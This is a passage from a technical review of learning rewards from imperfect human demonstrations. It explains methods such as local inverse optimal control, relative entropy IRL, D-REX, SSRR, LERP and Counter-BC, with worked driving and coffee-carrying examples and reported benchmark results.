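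$$\log P(u) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, g^{\top} H^{-1} g + \tfrac{1}{2} \log |{-H}| - \tfrac{d}{2} \log 2\pi$$

The first term is zero when the gradient is zero and negative otherwise, so it counts against any reward under which a small change would have improved the demonstration. The second term grows as the hill gets steeper. The learner therefore looks for a reward that puts the demonstration near the top of a sharp peak. (The paper's own final equation prints $|H|$ without the minus sign, although the line above it is correct. The sign matters because $|H|$ is negative at a peak when the number of action variables is odd, and a negative number has no real logarithm.)

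The formula fails if a candidate reward puts the demonstration in a valley, because the bell curve then turns upside down and its integral is infinite. To find a starting point where the formula works, Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature that bends the reward downwards equally in every direction. They keep doubling its weight until every demonstration is on a hill, then reduce it to zero during learning. They also treat the car or robot as responding linearly to small changes in its controls, so that computing time grows in proportion to the demonstration's length rather than its cube.

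### A forgotten motorway and a car off centre

The numbers here and in the discussion of effort are our own. Suppose the driver takes a country road with a total reward of 1, having forgotten about a motorway with a reward of 6. The learner considers two candidate rewards: the true one, and a false one under which the driver hates motorways and this motorway has a reward of −4. The two candidates are identical on the country road. If the learner treats each road as a single option, the country road has a probability of 0.7% under the true reward and 99.3% under the false one. With equal priors, a conventional learner then assigns a 99.3% probability to the driver hating motorways. Levine and Koltun's formula gives both candidates the same likelihood, so that probability stays at 50%.

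A driver who knew about the motorway and hated it would also leave the learner at 50%. Comparing a demonstration only with small changes to it keeps the learner from being misled by an oversight, but also keeps it from learning from a considered choice. Levine and Koltun acknowledge this drawback, noting that methods that assume global optimality can learn more from each demonstration when that assumption is true.

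The method does not give the same protection against a mistake that the driver makes all the way along the road. Let $u$ now be a single number, the car's distance in metres to the right of the lane's centre, and let the reward be

$$r(u) = -w\,(u - a)^2$$

where $a$ is the position the driver wants and $w$ is how much they care. The driver wants to be in the centre, so the true $a$ is 0, but they misjudge the width of the car and drive at 0.3. The gradient is $-2w(u-a)$ and the Hessian is $-2w$, which gives

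$$\log P(u) = -w\,(u-a)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \log \frac{w}{\pi}$$

If the designer fixes $a$ at 0, only $w$ is left to learn. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w = 1/(2 \times 0.3^2)$, or about 5.6. The learner correctly treats the 0.3 metres as an error by someone aiming for the centre. If $a$ is free, the best fit puts the target at 0.3. The first term then disappears and the likelihood keeps growing as $w$ grows, so the learner infers with ever greater confidence that the driver wanted to be exactly 0.3 metres off centre.

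When several demonstrations differ from one another, the learned weight is finite, but the learned target doesn't move back to the centre. Suppose the driver is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 metres off centre on three trips. With the target fixed at 0, the best weight is 5.2. With a free target, the learner fits a target of 0.3 and a weight of 75, which makes the three trips 55 times as probable as the best fit with the target at 0. Because the reward here is quadratic, the expansion is exact, so a maximum entropy learner that considered every position on the road would make the same mistake.

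A designer can therefore protect the learner from a consistent local error only by excluding rewards that would make the error desirable. To do that, the designer must know something about what the driver wants. Excluding those rewards would also be a mistake if the driver keeps right on purpose, to stay clear of oncoming lorries.

### What effort reveals about the coffee carrier

In the coffee example, noisy alternatives on both sides of a 75% spill taught the robot nothing about which way the user's preference ran. Small changes become informative once effort has a price. Suppose that the cup loses 90% of its coffee if the user leaves it alone, that each unit of correction with the joystick saves 15 percentage points, and that effort costs half the square of the correction. With a weight $\theta$ on the share spilled, the reward is

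$$r(u) = \theta\,(0.9 - 0.15u) - \tfrac{1}{2} u^2$$

The user makes one unit of correction and spills 75%. The gradient at $u = 1$ is $-0.15\,\theta - 1$, which is zero when $\theta$ is about −6.7. The learner correctly infers that the user dislikes spilling, because someone who didn't mind would not have touched the joystick. Jonnavittula and Losey use the same reasoning with their sparse inputs, but they have to generate a trajectory to compare against.

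The calculation depends on knowing what the joystick can do. If the learner wrongly assumes that a unit of correction saves 30 points, it infers a weight of −3.3, because under that assumption the user could have saved much more coffee with slightly more effort. The learner still correctly infers a dislike, but only half as strong. The formula puts no limit on $u$, so a similar error occurs when the user has already pushed the joystick as far as it goes.

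### Navigation, a robot arm and three styles of driving

Levine and Koltun's most direct test used simulated people taking steps across a plane with a reward peak in the middle and four pits around it. The learners received 25 evenly spaced bump-shaped features and the squared size of each step. One condition used the best paths overall as demonstrations. For the other, the researchers started from random actions and improved them until no small change helped, so the paths were only locally optimal.

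For each learned reward, they planned the best path from 32 new starting points and measured how far its true reward fell short of the best possible. They repeated each test eight times. Both versions of their method, one with a weighted sum of features and one with a more flexible reward, converged to the right behaviour from either kind of demonstration. A maximum entropy learner did not converge to it when the demonstrated paths were only locally optimal, regardless of how many it saw. That learner was also handicapped by having to divide the plane and the possible steps into a grid.

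The learner did better here than the motorway example would suggest. A single locally optimal path contains no evidence about a distant peak, but these paths began in different places, and each bump-shaped feature had the same weight in every demonstration. The learner could probably combine evidence from many paths to infer the reward across the whole plane. One driver on one road would provide no such evidence about the motorway.

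All the demonstrations in the robot arm experiment were globally optimal, so it didn't test learning from demonstrations that are only locally optimal. With a two-joint arm, only the flexible version could learn the reward from the position of the hand alone. Adding joints hardly changed the quality of the learned reward, but the maximum entropy learner became impractical with more than two joints.

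For the last experiment, people drove a simulated car by steering, accelerating and braking. The flexible version learned from sixteen 13-second examples of an aggressive driver who cut off other cars, an evasive driver who was fast but kept clear of them, and a tailgater. Nobody knew the true rewards, so Levine and Koltun compared the learned driving with human drives that they had held back. The last two columns give the time spent within two car lengths of another car:

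| Style | Driver | Average speed | Time behind | Time in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 km/h | 3.5 s | 12.5 s |
| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 km/h | 3.5 s | 16.7 s |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 km/h | 7.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 km/h | 4.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 km/h | 111.0 s | 0.0 s |
| Tailgater | Human | 115.3 km/h | 99.5 s | 7.0 s |

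Levine and Koltun consider these statistics similar, and the three styles are easy to tell apart. But the learned tailgater is 15% slower than the human one and never gets in front of anybody. A learner that copied a driver's consistent mistakes would also score better on this comparison than one that corrected them, so the experiment provides little evidence about recovering what flawed drivers want.

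The method needs features that change smoothly, because it uses their derivatives. A feature that is 1 if the coffee cup tips over and 0 otherwise has no gradient until the moment it tips. Levine and Koltun also restrict the method to tasks of fixed length in which actions have predictable results, which excludes a joystick with random noise.

### A sampling distribution as an assumed choice set

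Another way to avoid the full denominator is to estimate it from a sample of trajectories. The method of Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, starts from a baseline distribution $Q$ over trajectories. It looks for the distribution closest to $Q$ whose average features match the demonstrator's to within a small tolerance. The solution is the Boltzmann formula with an extra factor:

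$$P(\xi \mid \theta) = \frac{Q(\xi)\, e^{\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} Q(\xi')\, e^{\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi')}}$$

The baseline works like an assumed choice set with degrees of membership. A trajectory with a $Q$ of zero is outside the set, and one with a small $Q$ counts for little unless its reward is very high. In the original coffee example, the robot included three outcomes that the user couldn't produce. Our own calculation shows what happens if it includes them with less weight (beta is 5, and 75 and 100% share the rest of the baseline equally):

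| Baseline probability of each of 0, 25 and 50% | "Avoid spilling" after a 75% spill |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 0% | 78% |

A robot that suspects its user can't keep the cup upright therefore doesn't have to treat that as impossible. It does have to be quite doubtful, because a 5% chance for each of the better outcomes is still enough to lead it to the wrong conclusion.

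In practice, the computer may draw its samples from some other distribution, $\pi$. Boularias and colleagues correct for the difference by weighting each sampled trajectory by $Q(\xi)/\pi(\xi)$, a technique called importance sampling. With these weights and enough samples, what the learner infers depends on $Q$, and the choice of $\pi$ affects only the speed and accuracy of the calculation. Without the weights, $\pi$ takes the place of $Q$.

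The method doesn't assume that the demonstrator is an expert, but it still reproduces a clumsy person's results because, as in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the learned distribution matches the demonstrator's average features, here within the tolerance. Boularias and colleagues tested the method with competent demonstrators, giving the learner ten expert demonstrations on a simulated racetrack and a 50-by-50 grid. It recovered rewards close to the true ones in both, whereas a maximum entropy learner that had to estimate how the grid worked missed the reward for reaching the goal.

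The researchers also recorded 17 human movements in a game where the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. Ten successful movements served as demonstrations. They altered the other seven slightly so that the ball missed, then used the learned reward to improve them. After 1,000 sampled trajectories, the ball landed in the cup every time. One of the 29 basic features recorded whether the ball was in the cup, so the designers had already built the criterion for success into the features.

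### Samples from near the demonstration

The path-integral method of Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, samples alternatives near the demonstrations and requires only that the demonstrations be locally optimal. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights removes features that contribute little. The researchers used the method to choose an arm posture when several postures put the hand in the same place, and to plan whole movements for grasping. People taught the robot by moving its arm, for example into the posture they preferred for picking up a torch (Autonomous Motion Department, *Inverse Optimal Control*). Kalakrishnan and colleagues report better results than earlier algorithms on problems with many dimensions.

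Their method dropped the importance weights. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) object in *Guided Cost Learning* that this makes the estimate inconsistent: it doesn't converge to the right answer even with unlimited samples. In a small test where they knew the true distribution, they needed the weights to recover it.

The objection is correct if the person's choice should be compared with all possible trajectories. But if they could only have produced something near the demonstration, the unweighted sample may better describe the options they had. Even then, the strength of the inferred preference depends on the designer's sampling noise. In our own calculation for the driver at 0.3 metres, the target is fixed at 0 and the alternatives come from a normal distribution around the demonstration. Without importance weights, the best $w$ is 2.9 if the standard deviation is 0.1 metres, 3.4 if it is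 0.3 and 5.1 if it is 1. With the weights, it is 5.6 in every case. Leaving out the weights preserves the direction of the preference and, in this example, understates its strength by less than a factor of two.

Finn and colleagues change the sample during learning. Their robot improves its behaviour under the current reward estimate, adds the resulting trajectories to the sample and estimates the reward again. With small batches, they also had to include the demonstrations among the alternatives, because the likelihood could otherwise grow without limit. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot meets the same requirement by adding every demonstration to its assumed choice set.

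People guided a real robot's arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations of placing a plate in a rack or pouring almonds into a cup. The new method placed the plate every time and poured successfully 84.7% of the time. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning never placed the plate and poured successfully 10% of the time. But when the researchers kept only the new method's learned reward for pouring and planned new movements from it, success fell to 34%. They acknowledge that for complex movements the learned rewards tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that none of the earlier sampling methods they tried learned a good global reward either.

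That result shows a practical difficulty with local methods. A reward that is accurate near the demonstrations can improve a movement that is already roughly right, but a robot in a new kitchen first has to find such a movement. *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation* (Byravan, Monfort and colleagues, 2015) points out that local methods in general depend on good reference trajectories, which may not be available when the robot has to act.

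### Using a planner to find the alternatives

Recent work has moved away from nearby samples. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, argue that small variations on a demonstration may not include the informative failures. Their method uses a planner to find the best trajectory under the current cost estimate, compares that trajectory with the demonstration and adjusts the weights. It accepts an adjustment only if the next planned trajectory is closer to the demonstration in its features or its cost. Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces*, had already added planned trajectories to a growing sample, but the newer method can discard all but the latest.

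Mehrdad and colleagues tested it on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to reach a target among four boxes. Early in learning, the planner produced a trajectory that went straight to the target and through the boxes, which no small variation on the demonstration had done, and this showed the learner that the boxes mattered. The table compares the method with Aghasadeghi and Bretl's and with a 2010 version of the path-integral method. Costs are in tens of thousands, measured with the true weights, and lower is better:

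| Source of the weights | Trajectories sampled | Cost, same task | Cost, boxes and target moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrdad and colleagues | 14 | 8.6 | 365 |
| Aghasadeghi and Bretl | 55 | 8.9 | 394 |
| Path-integral method (2010) | 20 | 323 (missed the target) | 380 (missed the target) |
| True weights | none | 7.6 | 183 |

In the new environment, the trajectory planned with the learned weights avoided the boxes, as anyone would have wanted, while the one planned with the "true" weights hit them. The learned weights still appear to do twice as badly, because reward was measured with the "true" weights, which the researchers had tuned for the first environment.

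The demonstration in these tests came from the planner, run with the true weights, rather than from a person, so it was better than every alternative the planner could offer. A follow-up, *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), extends the method to several demonstrations to study how people reach for things, where the aim is to reproduce their habits. It also keeps only the latest planned trajectory, because this made learning faster.

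The coffee carrier would do worse. If the planner can use every motion the arm is capable of, any positive cost on spilling leads it to an upright trip that spills nothing. The learner then compares the user's 75% spill with that trip. For a cost of $w$ on the share spilled, the spill has a probability of $1/(1 + e^{0.75w})$. Mehrdad and colleagues don't allow negative weights, so this probability is highest when $w$ is zero. The robot therefore concludes that the user doesn't care about spilling, though it can't conclude that they want to spill. To avoid this, the planner would have to control the arm through the user's joystick, with the user's skill.

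## Is behaviour near a demonstration worse, or closer to what the person meant?

So far, the learner has compared a demonstration with nearby behaviour without knowing which was better. Two other approaches start with an assumption about which is better. One adds random errors to the demonstration and assumes the result is worse. The other assumes the person made errors, so the action they intended probably lies close to the one they showed.

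These assumptions can conflict over the same alternative. The driver who misjudges the width of the car keeps 0.3 metres to the right of the lane's centre. If a random error moved the car 0.1 metres to the left, the new drive would be worse under the first assumption, but under the second it would be something the driver may have intended.

### Ranking behaviour by how much noise it contains

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, introduced the best-known method of the first kind, D-REX, which Jonnavittula and Losey's noise learner simplified. The full method has five steps:

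1. A neural network learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. This is behaviour cloning, and the result is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions.
2. The computer runs the clone at several noise levels. At noise level $\eta$, the clone takes a random action with probability $\eta$ and its predicted action otherwise.
3. The computer ranks every trajectory with less noise above every trajectory with more.
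4. A second network learns a reward for each state, so that the higher-ranked trajectory in each pair tends to have the higher total. It uses the Boltzmann formula with two options, as Mehta and Losey's learner did.
5. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns as much of this reward as possible.

The learner can improve on the demonstrator because some behaviour may earn a higher learned reward than even the cleanest trajectory. If a simulated robot runs more slowly as the noise increases, the network learns to reward speed, and reinforcement learning can then find a faster run than any in the demonstrations. A feature that is equally common at every noise level gets little or no weight.

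Brown and colleagues describe the path-integral and relative entropy methods as special cases of D-REX that use a single noise level and a reward that is a weighted sum of given features.

### A condition for beating the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which a learned policy must outperform the demonstrations. Let $J$ be the expected total of the true reward, with each step counting $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, where $\gamma$ is slightly below one. If the learned reward is a weighted sum of features whose absolute weights add up to at most one, the learner beats the demonstrator whenever

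$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > d_\Phi + \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The left-hand side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best policy, $\pi^*$. On the right, $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state. The term $d_\Phi$ is the largest difference, for any one feature, between what the learned policy accumulates and what the best policy accumulates.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the true reward is between 0 and 1 at each step, so no policy can earn more than 100. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.05, the last term is 10, and the learner is guaranteed to beat any demonstrator who falls short of the best policy by more than 10 plus $d_\Phi$. If the error can reach 0.5, the last term is 100 and the guarantee never applies, because no demonstrator can fall short by more than 100.

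Under this condition, bad demonstrators are the easiest to outperform. But the condition applies to any method of learning a reward, and nobody can check it without knowing the true reward. D-REX also needs a demonstrator who is clearly better than random, or its rankings will be wrong.

Rankings are meant to keep the reward error small. Brown and colleagues show that each correct ranking, if drawn at random, eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven would eliminate 99% of them. They acknowledge that nobody can draw such rankings without knowing the true reward, and they use noise to generate rankings instead. If noise improves the behaviour, the ranking is backwards and becomes evidence against the true reward.

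### Results on games and simulated robots

In 2019, Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. The demonstrators were partly trained computer programs. Each robot task had one demonstration of 1,000 steps, and each game had ten demonstrations. The table gives the true scores, which the learner never saw. The last column shows what a program achieved when its only reward was one point for every moment it stayed in the game:

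| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward for survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 1,168 | 2,072 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged robot) | 188 | 973 | not tested |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

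D-REX beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong. Its Q*bert score came from a known loophole in the game that gives almost unlimited points. Excluding Q*bert, D-REX improved on the best demonstration by an average of 39% across the Atari games.

The survival column shows that staying alive was enough to beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, so a learner could have done well in those games while inferring little about the demonstrator's aims. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence that a learner inferred those aims, because a player can survive in them indefinitely without scoring.

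Brown and colleagues also used the true reward to choose the best of three training runs, and these scores come from that run. On Hopper, scores varied widely between attempts, with a standard deviation of 1,574. An older imitation method scored higher there, at 2,700.

### How much worse does noise make the behaviour?

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but ignores the distances between them. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, argue that this distorts the reward. Suppose that three trajectories, from least to most noisy, have total rewards $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, and hold the first and last fixed. The probability of the two rankings that involve the middle one is

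$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} \times \frac{e^{r_2}}{e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}$$

This is highest when $r_2$ is halfway between the other two. With noise levels of 0, 50 and 100%, the middle trajectory therefore gets a reward halfway between the extremes. With levels of 0, 1 and 100%, it gets the same reward, although 1% noise barely changes the behaviour.

The proof exaggerates the problem by treating the three totals as numbers that can vary independently. D-REX's network scores individual states, and a trajectory with 1% noise usually passes through nearly the same states as one with none, so their totals will usually be similar whatever the ranking formula favours.

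To find out how noise really affects performance, Chen and colleagues trained programs on five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks and then added noise to their actions. Performance followed an S-shaped curve:

$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1+\exp(-k(\eta - x_0))} + y_0$$

The four constants set the curve's height, steepness and position, and they differ between tasks. On average, the curve explained 99.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 81.2% for the relationship that D-REX assumes. However, these programs had finished training and played about as well as they could, so noise was unlikely to improve their play. The experiment did not test how noise affects someone who makes the same mistake every time.

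Their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), fits such a curve without access to the true reward. It starts with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which one network learns a reward that separates the demonstrations from an imitator's behaviour, while the imitator learns to earn that reward. SSRR then adds noise to the imitator, scores the resulting trajectories with this first reward and fits the S-shaped curve to the scores. Finally, it trains a new reward network so that each trajectory's total reward matches the curve's prediction for its noise level.

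The first reward can be unreliable for noisy behaviour, because its network trained only on the demonstrations and the imitator's own actions. Chen and colleagues therefore also add noise to the imitator during this first stage, a variant they call Noisy-AIRL. The next table shows how closely the learned rewards correlated with the true ones, depending on where the noisy trajectories came from:

| Task | D-REX, from a clone | D-REX, from Noisy-AIRL | SSRR, from a clone | SSRR, from Noisy-AIRL |
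|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | −0.02 | 0.88 | −0.05 | 0.94 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.97 |

On Hopper, better trajectories account for nearly all of the improvement, and fitting the curve adds little. On Ant, the improvement needed both changes. The correlations on Hopper and Ant are more meaningful than usual because Chen and colleagues switched off the rule that ends an attempt when the robot gets into a bad position. They note that with that rule, even a constant reward for each step would correlate almost perfectly with the true reward.

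Policies trained on the SSRR rewards scored 2,853 on HalfCheetah, 3,298 on Hopper and 3,944 on Ant. D-REX scored 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185 on the same tasks, and the average demonstration scored between 1,085 and 1,157 on each. For both methods, the researchers trained on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true one. A designer could not select a reward this way in someone's home, where the true reward is unknown.

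Chen and colleagues also taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis. They guided the arm through five deliberately mediocre strokes, which were slow, had little spin and only just cleared the net. SSRR's successful strokes were on average 32% faster than the demonstrations. The ball's downward acceleration, which includes gravity, was 14% higher, and the researchers report 40% more topspin. The arm succeeded on 75% of attempts with SSRR and 20% with the adversarial method alone. The researchers saw the strokes get clearly worse as they added noise, so these demonstrations suited the method well.

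In a follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021), Chen, Paleja and Gombolay identify two weaknesses of random noise. How much the noise worsens behaviour depends on whether it occurs at an important moment, and noisy trajectories may not cover all the ways of doing a task badly. They therefore tried more systematic ways to degrade behaviour, and learned rewards at least as accurate as SSRR's. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) later used contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing examples, to help the reward generalise.

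### Mistakes as a misjudged reward

Huo, Wang and Xu (2023), in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, give a different explanation for why demonstrations fall short. In their model, the demonstrator acts well but misjudges how rewarding each action is:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + b\,\varepsilon$$

Here $r$ is the true reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $b$ is the size of the error and $\varepsilon$ is a random number. The demonstrator gets a new random error for each action and picks the action that seems best. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the probability of each action is approximately

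$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{1-\gamma}{b}\, Q^*(s,a)\right)$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total future reward from taking action $a$ and acting perfectly afterwards. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with beta equal to $(1-\gamma)/b$. A demonstrator who misjudges rewards in this way therefore behaves just like one who makes slips. The equivalence depends on drawing a new error every time. A driver who always misjudges the width of the car has the same error on every trip, so the model doesn't cover that driver.

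From this model, Huo and colleagues derive an upper bound on the difference in performance between two noise levels. The bound is proportional to

$$c = \sqrt{\log \eta_{\text{high}} - \log \eta_{\text{low}}}$$

Their method, LERP, ranks trajectories as D-REX does but divides the reward difference between two trajectories by $c$. For noise levels of 5 and 25%, $c$ is 1.27, and for 75 and 95% it is 0.49. The first pair therefore needs a reward difference 2.6 times as large for its ranking to be as probable as the second pair's, although the noise levels in each pair differ by 20 percentage points. This partly addresses Chen and colleagues' objection, but the true difference may be well below the bound. The formula also fails at zero noise, where the logarithm is infinite, even though the robot tests included that level.

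LERP earned the highest average score on 10 of 12 robot tasks and Atari games, and it beat the best demonstration on nine. On Ant, it scored 613, while a plain clone scored 697. On Q*bert, D-REX scored almost three times as much as LERP.

Huo and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on trajectories from a program more skilled than the demonstrator. On HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid (a simulated human figure), LERP's reward had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward. On Hopper the correlation was −0.62, so the learned reward tended to give better trajectories lower scores. Yet the program trained on that reward scored 2,809 on Hopper, compared with 973 for a plain clone. A learned reward can therefore lead to much better behaviour and still rank skilled performances incorrectly, which matters more than the score if the aim is to learn what someone prefers.

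### Looking for the intended action nearby

Sagheb and Losey take the second approach in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*. Their method, Counter-BC, treats nearby actions as ones the person may have been trying to show. In Losey's earlier paper with Jonnavittula, from 2020, the robot treated nearby trajectories as options the person had rejected.

The method assumes that the person had an ideal action $a^*$ in mind for each state $s$, but showed

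$$a = a^* + e$$

where $e$ is a random error whose distribution the robot doesn't know. For each demonstrated action, the robot considers all the actions within a radius $\Delta$:

$$C(s,a) = \{a' : \|a' - a\| \le \Delta\}$$

The robot learns a policy $\pi$ directly, without inferring a reward. Write $\hat\pi$ for the same policy restricted to the actions in $C(s,a)$, with its probabilities rescaled to add up to one. For each demonstrated action, training minimises

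$$H(\hat\pi) + D_{KL}(\hat\pi, \pi)$$

The first term is the entropy of the restricted policy, which is low when the policy strongly favours one nearby action. The second term measures how much the full policy differs from the restricted one. With a finite list of actions, it simplifies to $-\log \pi(C)$, where $\pi(C)$ is the probability that the full policy chooses an action in the set $C$.

A policy that puts all its probability on one action inside the set has a loss of zero, whichever action it is. One that splits its probability equally among five actions inside the set has a loss of $\log 5$, about 1.6. One that puts 80% on a single action inside the set and 20% outside it has a loss of about 0.22, and one that puts all its probability on an action outside the set has an infinite loss.

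For a single state, then, nothing favours the demonstrated action over any other in the set. The choice depends on what the robot learns for other states. A neural network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so training tends to produce actions that change smoothly from one state to the next. Sagheb and Losey expect these smooth actions to be closer to what the person meant than the irregular ones in the demonstration.

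### The effect of a wider radius

When $\Delta$ is zero, each set contains only the demonstrated action and the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning. As $\Delta$ grows, the robot can smooth out larger errors, but it can also smooth out details the person wanted. If the sets include every possible action, any deterministic policy has zero loss, whatever the demonstrations were.

Sagheb and Losey illustrate this with a simulated person who tries to follow the V-shaped function $|s| - 0.5$ but makes random errors of up to 0.5 in either direction. Ordinary behaviour cloning reproduces some of the errors. A moderate radius removes much of the irregularity, but a very large one shifts the robot's behaviour from the V towards a straight line.

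They suggest rescaling the actions to a maximum size of one and using a radius between 0.2 for skilled teachers and 0.5 for beginners. In tests with human demonstrations, widening the radius improved performance up to a point and then made it worse, and performance could fall below that of ordinary behaviour cloning. Choosing the radius in advance therefore requires some idea of how large the person's errors are.

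### Simulated tasks and air hockey

Sagheb and Losey recruited 20 Virginia Tech students to steer a car through an intersection, balance a pole on a cart and drive around a racetrack. They pooled the students' demonstrations and trained Counter-BC and four competitors on random samples. For a fourth task, picking up a can and dropping it in the right bin, they used 300 existing demonstrations by six people of varying skill. The table shows how much better Counter-BC performed than each competitor:

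| Task | Ordinary cloning | Cloning that weights states by estimated expertise | Cloning with a memory of recent states | Cloning that favours common actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 10% | 144% | 8% | 9% |
| Pole balancing | 39% | 129% | 51% | 38% |
| Racetrack | 2,370% | 1,179% | 276% | 563% |
| Can | 21% | 13% | 15% | 11% |

The enormous racetrack figures probably mean that the competitors barely moved. The method that weights states by expertise was also at a disadvantage, because its original version requires information about who gave each demonstration.

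The researchers repeated the first three tasks with simulated teachers who took the best action plus random noise. Counter-BC outperformed the other methods when the noise was uniform or bell-shaped. When the teacher made only occasional mistakes, the method that favours common actions sometimes did best, as one would expect. With perfect teachers, all the methods performed about equally well, and Counter-BC's advantage grew with the noise. On the racetrack, though, every method did little better than chance when the noise was very strong.

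All the simulated errors were centred on the right action, so they averaged out. With unlimited data, an ordinary clone that learned the average action in each state would also recover the right one. Counter-BC's advantage in these tests therefore seems to come from using limited data better, and the tests don't show whether it can correct errors that all go in the same direction.

In the final experiment, the same 20 students used a joystick to make a real robot arm play air hockey. After a few minutes of practice, each played for two minutes, sometimes missing the puck or hitting it off centre. The researchers pooled the recordings and trained each method ten times on each of five amounts of data, ranging from 10 to 160 seconds of play.

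Counter-BC hit the puck more often and took less time per hit than ordinary cloning and the two other methods, and these differences were all statistically significant. It also moved the arm a shorter distance per hit than two of the three. The third, which weights states by expertise, matched it on distance because it kept the arm close to its starting position and often missed.

Those significance tests treat the 50 training runs of each method as the sample. Every run used recordings from the same 20 people, so the tests show that the result is stable when the robot is retrained, but give less evidence about how it would vary with other people. Sagheb and Losey also don't report how often the students hit the puck, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the robot played better than they did.

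Counter-BC has a practical advantage over D-REX because it learns entirely from recordings. D-REX needed a million simulated steps of practice for each robot task and 50 million frames for each game. But Counter-BC learns only a policy, so the robot has no reward from which to work out new behaviour if the table or the controls change. Sagheb and Losey say that Counter-BC suits tasks with one right way to act and teachers who share a goal. If some people pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the robot will probably learn only one of these routes.

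### Near errors and far ones

Both assumptions can be correct, but at different distances from the demonstration. If a driver tends to wander by a few centimetres, a tiny change to the steering is about as likely to help as to hurt, but turning the wheel at random for a minute will almost certainly make the drive worse. So a learner could treat close alternatives as possibly what the person meant, and distant ones as worse.

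Brown and colleagues similarly discarded pairs of robot trajectories whose noise levels differed by less than 30 percentage points, because the rankings of close pairs were less reliable. Huo and colleagues instead give close pairs more weight. In their tests, LERP ranked the most similar pairs correctly 82.0% of the time, compared with 76.3% for D-REX, so close pairs can still be useful when more noise makes behaviour worse.

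### When noise corrects a consistent mistake

The ordering fails if the demonstrator makes the same mistake every time and random actions would sometimes avoid it. The examples from here on are our own unless a source is named. Suppose that the clone of a coffee carrier always spills 75% of the cup, and that adding noise means replacing some of its trips with random joystick input. What D-REX learns depends on how much coffee the random trips spill:

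| Average spill with random input | No noise | Half the trips random | All trips random | What the ranking implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 82.5% | 90% | Spilling is bad |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | Nothing about average spills |
| 50% | 75% | 62.5% | 50% | Spilling is good |

In the first row, the robot learns the right preference and can then spill less than the user did. In the last row, it learns to empty the cup. D-REX assumes the demonstrator does better than random input, so it would not be expected to work in that case.

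However, a demonstrator can be better than random overall and still worse in one respect. Suppose someone drives well but habitually follows the car in front too closely and wishes they didn't. Random steering and braking would soon leave them far behind it, so the noisier drives would have larger gaps, and the learner could conclude that the driver likes small ones.

Brown and colleagues' own analysis of noise shows when this happens. Suppose that there are $n$ possible actions, only one is right in each state, and the clone chooses it with probability $p$. After some rearranging, their formula for the proportion of wrong actions at noise level $\eta$ is

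$$1 - p + \eta\left(p - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

More noise means more mistakes if $p$ is above $1/n$, and fewer if $p$ is below it. Brown and colleagues assume that $p$ is the same in every state and that $n$ is large, which nearly rules out the second case.

A consistent mistake breaks the assumption about $p$. Suppose a joystick has four directions, and the user always pushes the right way except in the 10% of states where the cup needs straightening, when they always push the wrong way. Completely random input raises the overall proportion of mistakes from 10% to 75%, but lowers it from 100% to 75% in the states where the cup needs straightening. D-REX would correctly learn that random input is worse overall, but it might also learn that straightening the cup is bad, because only the noisy trips include it.

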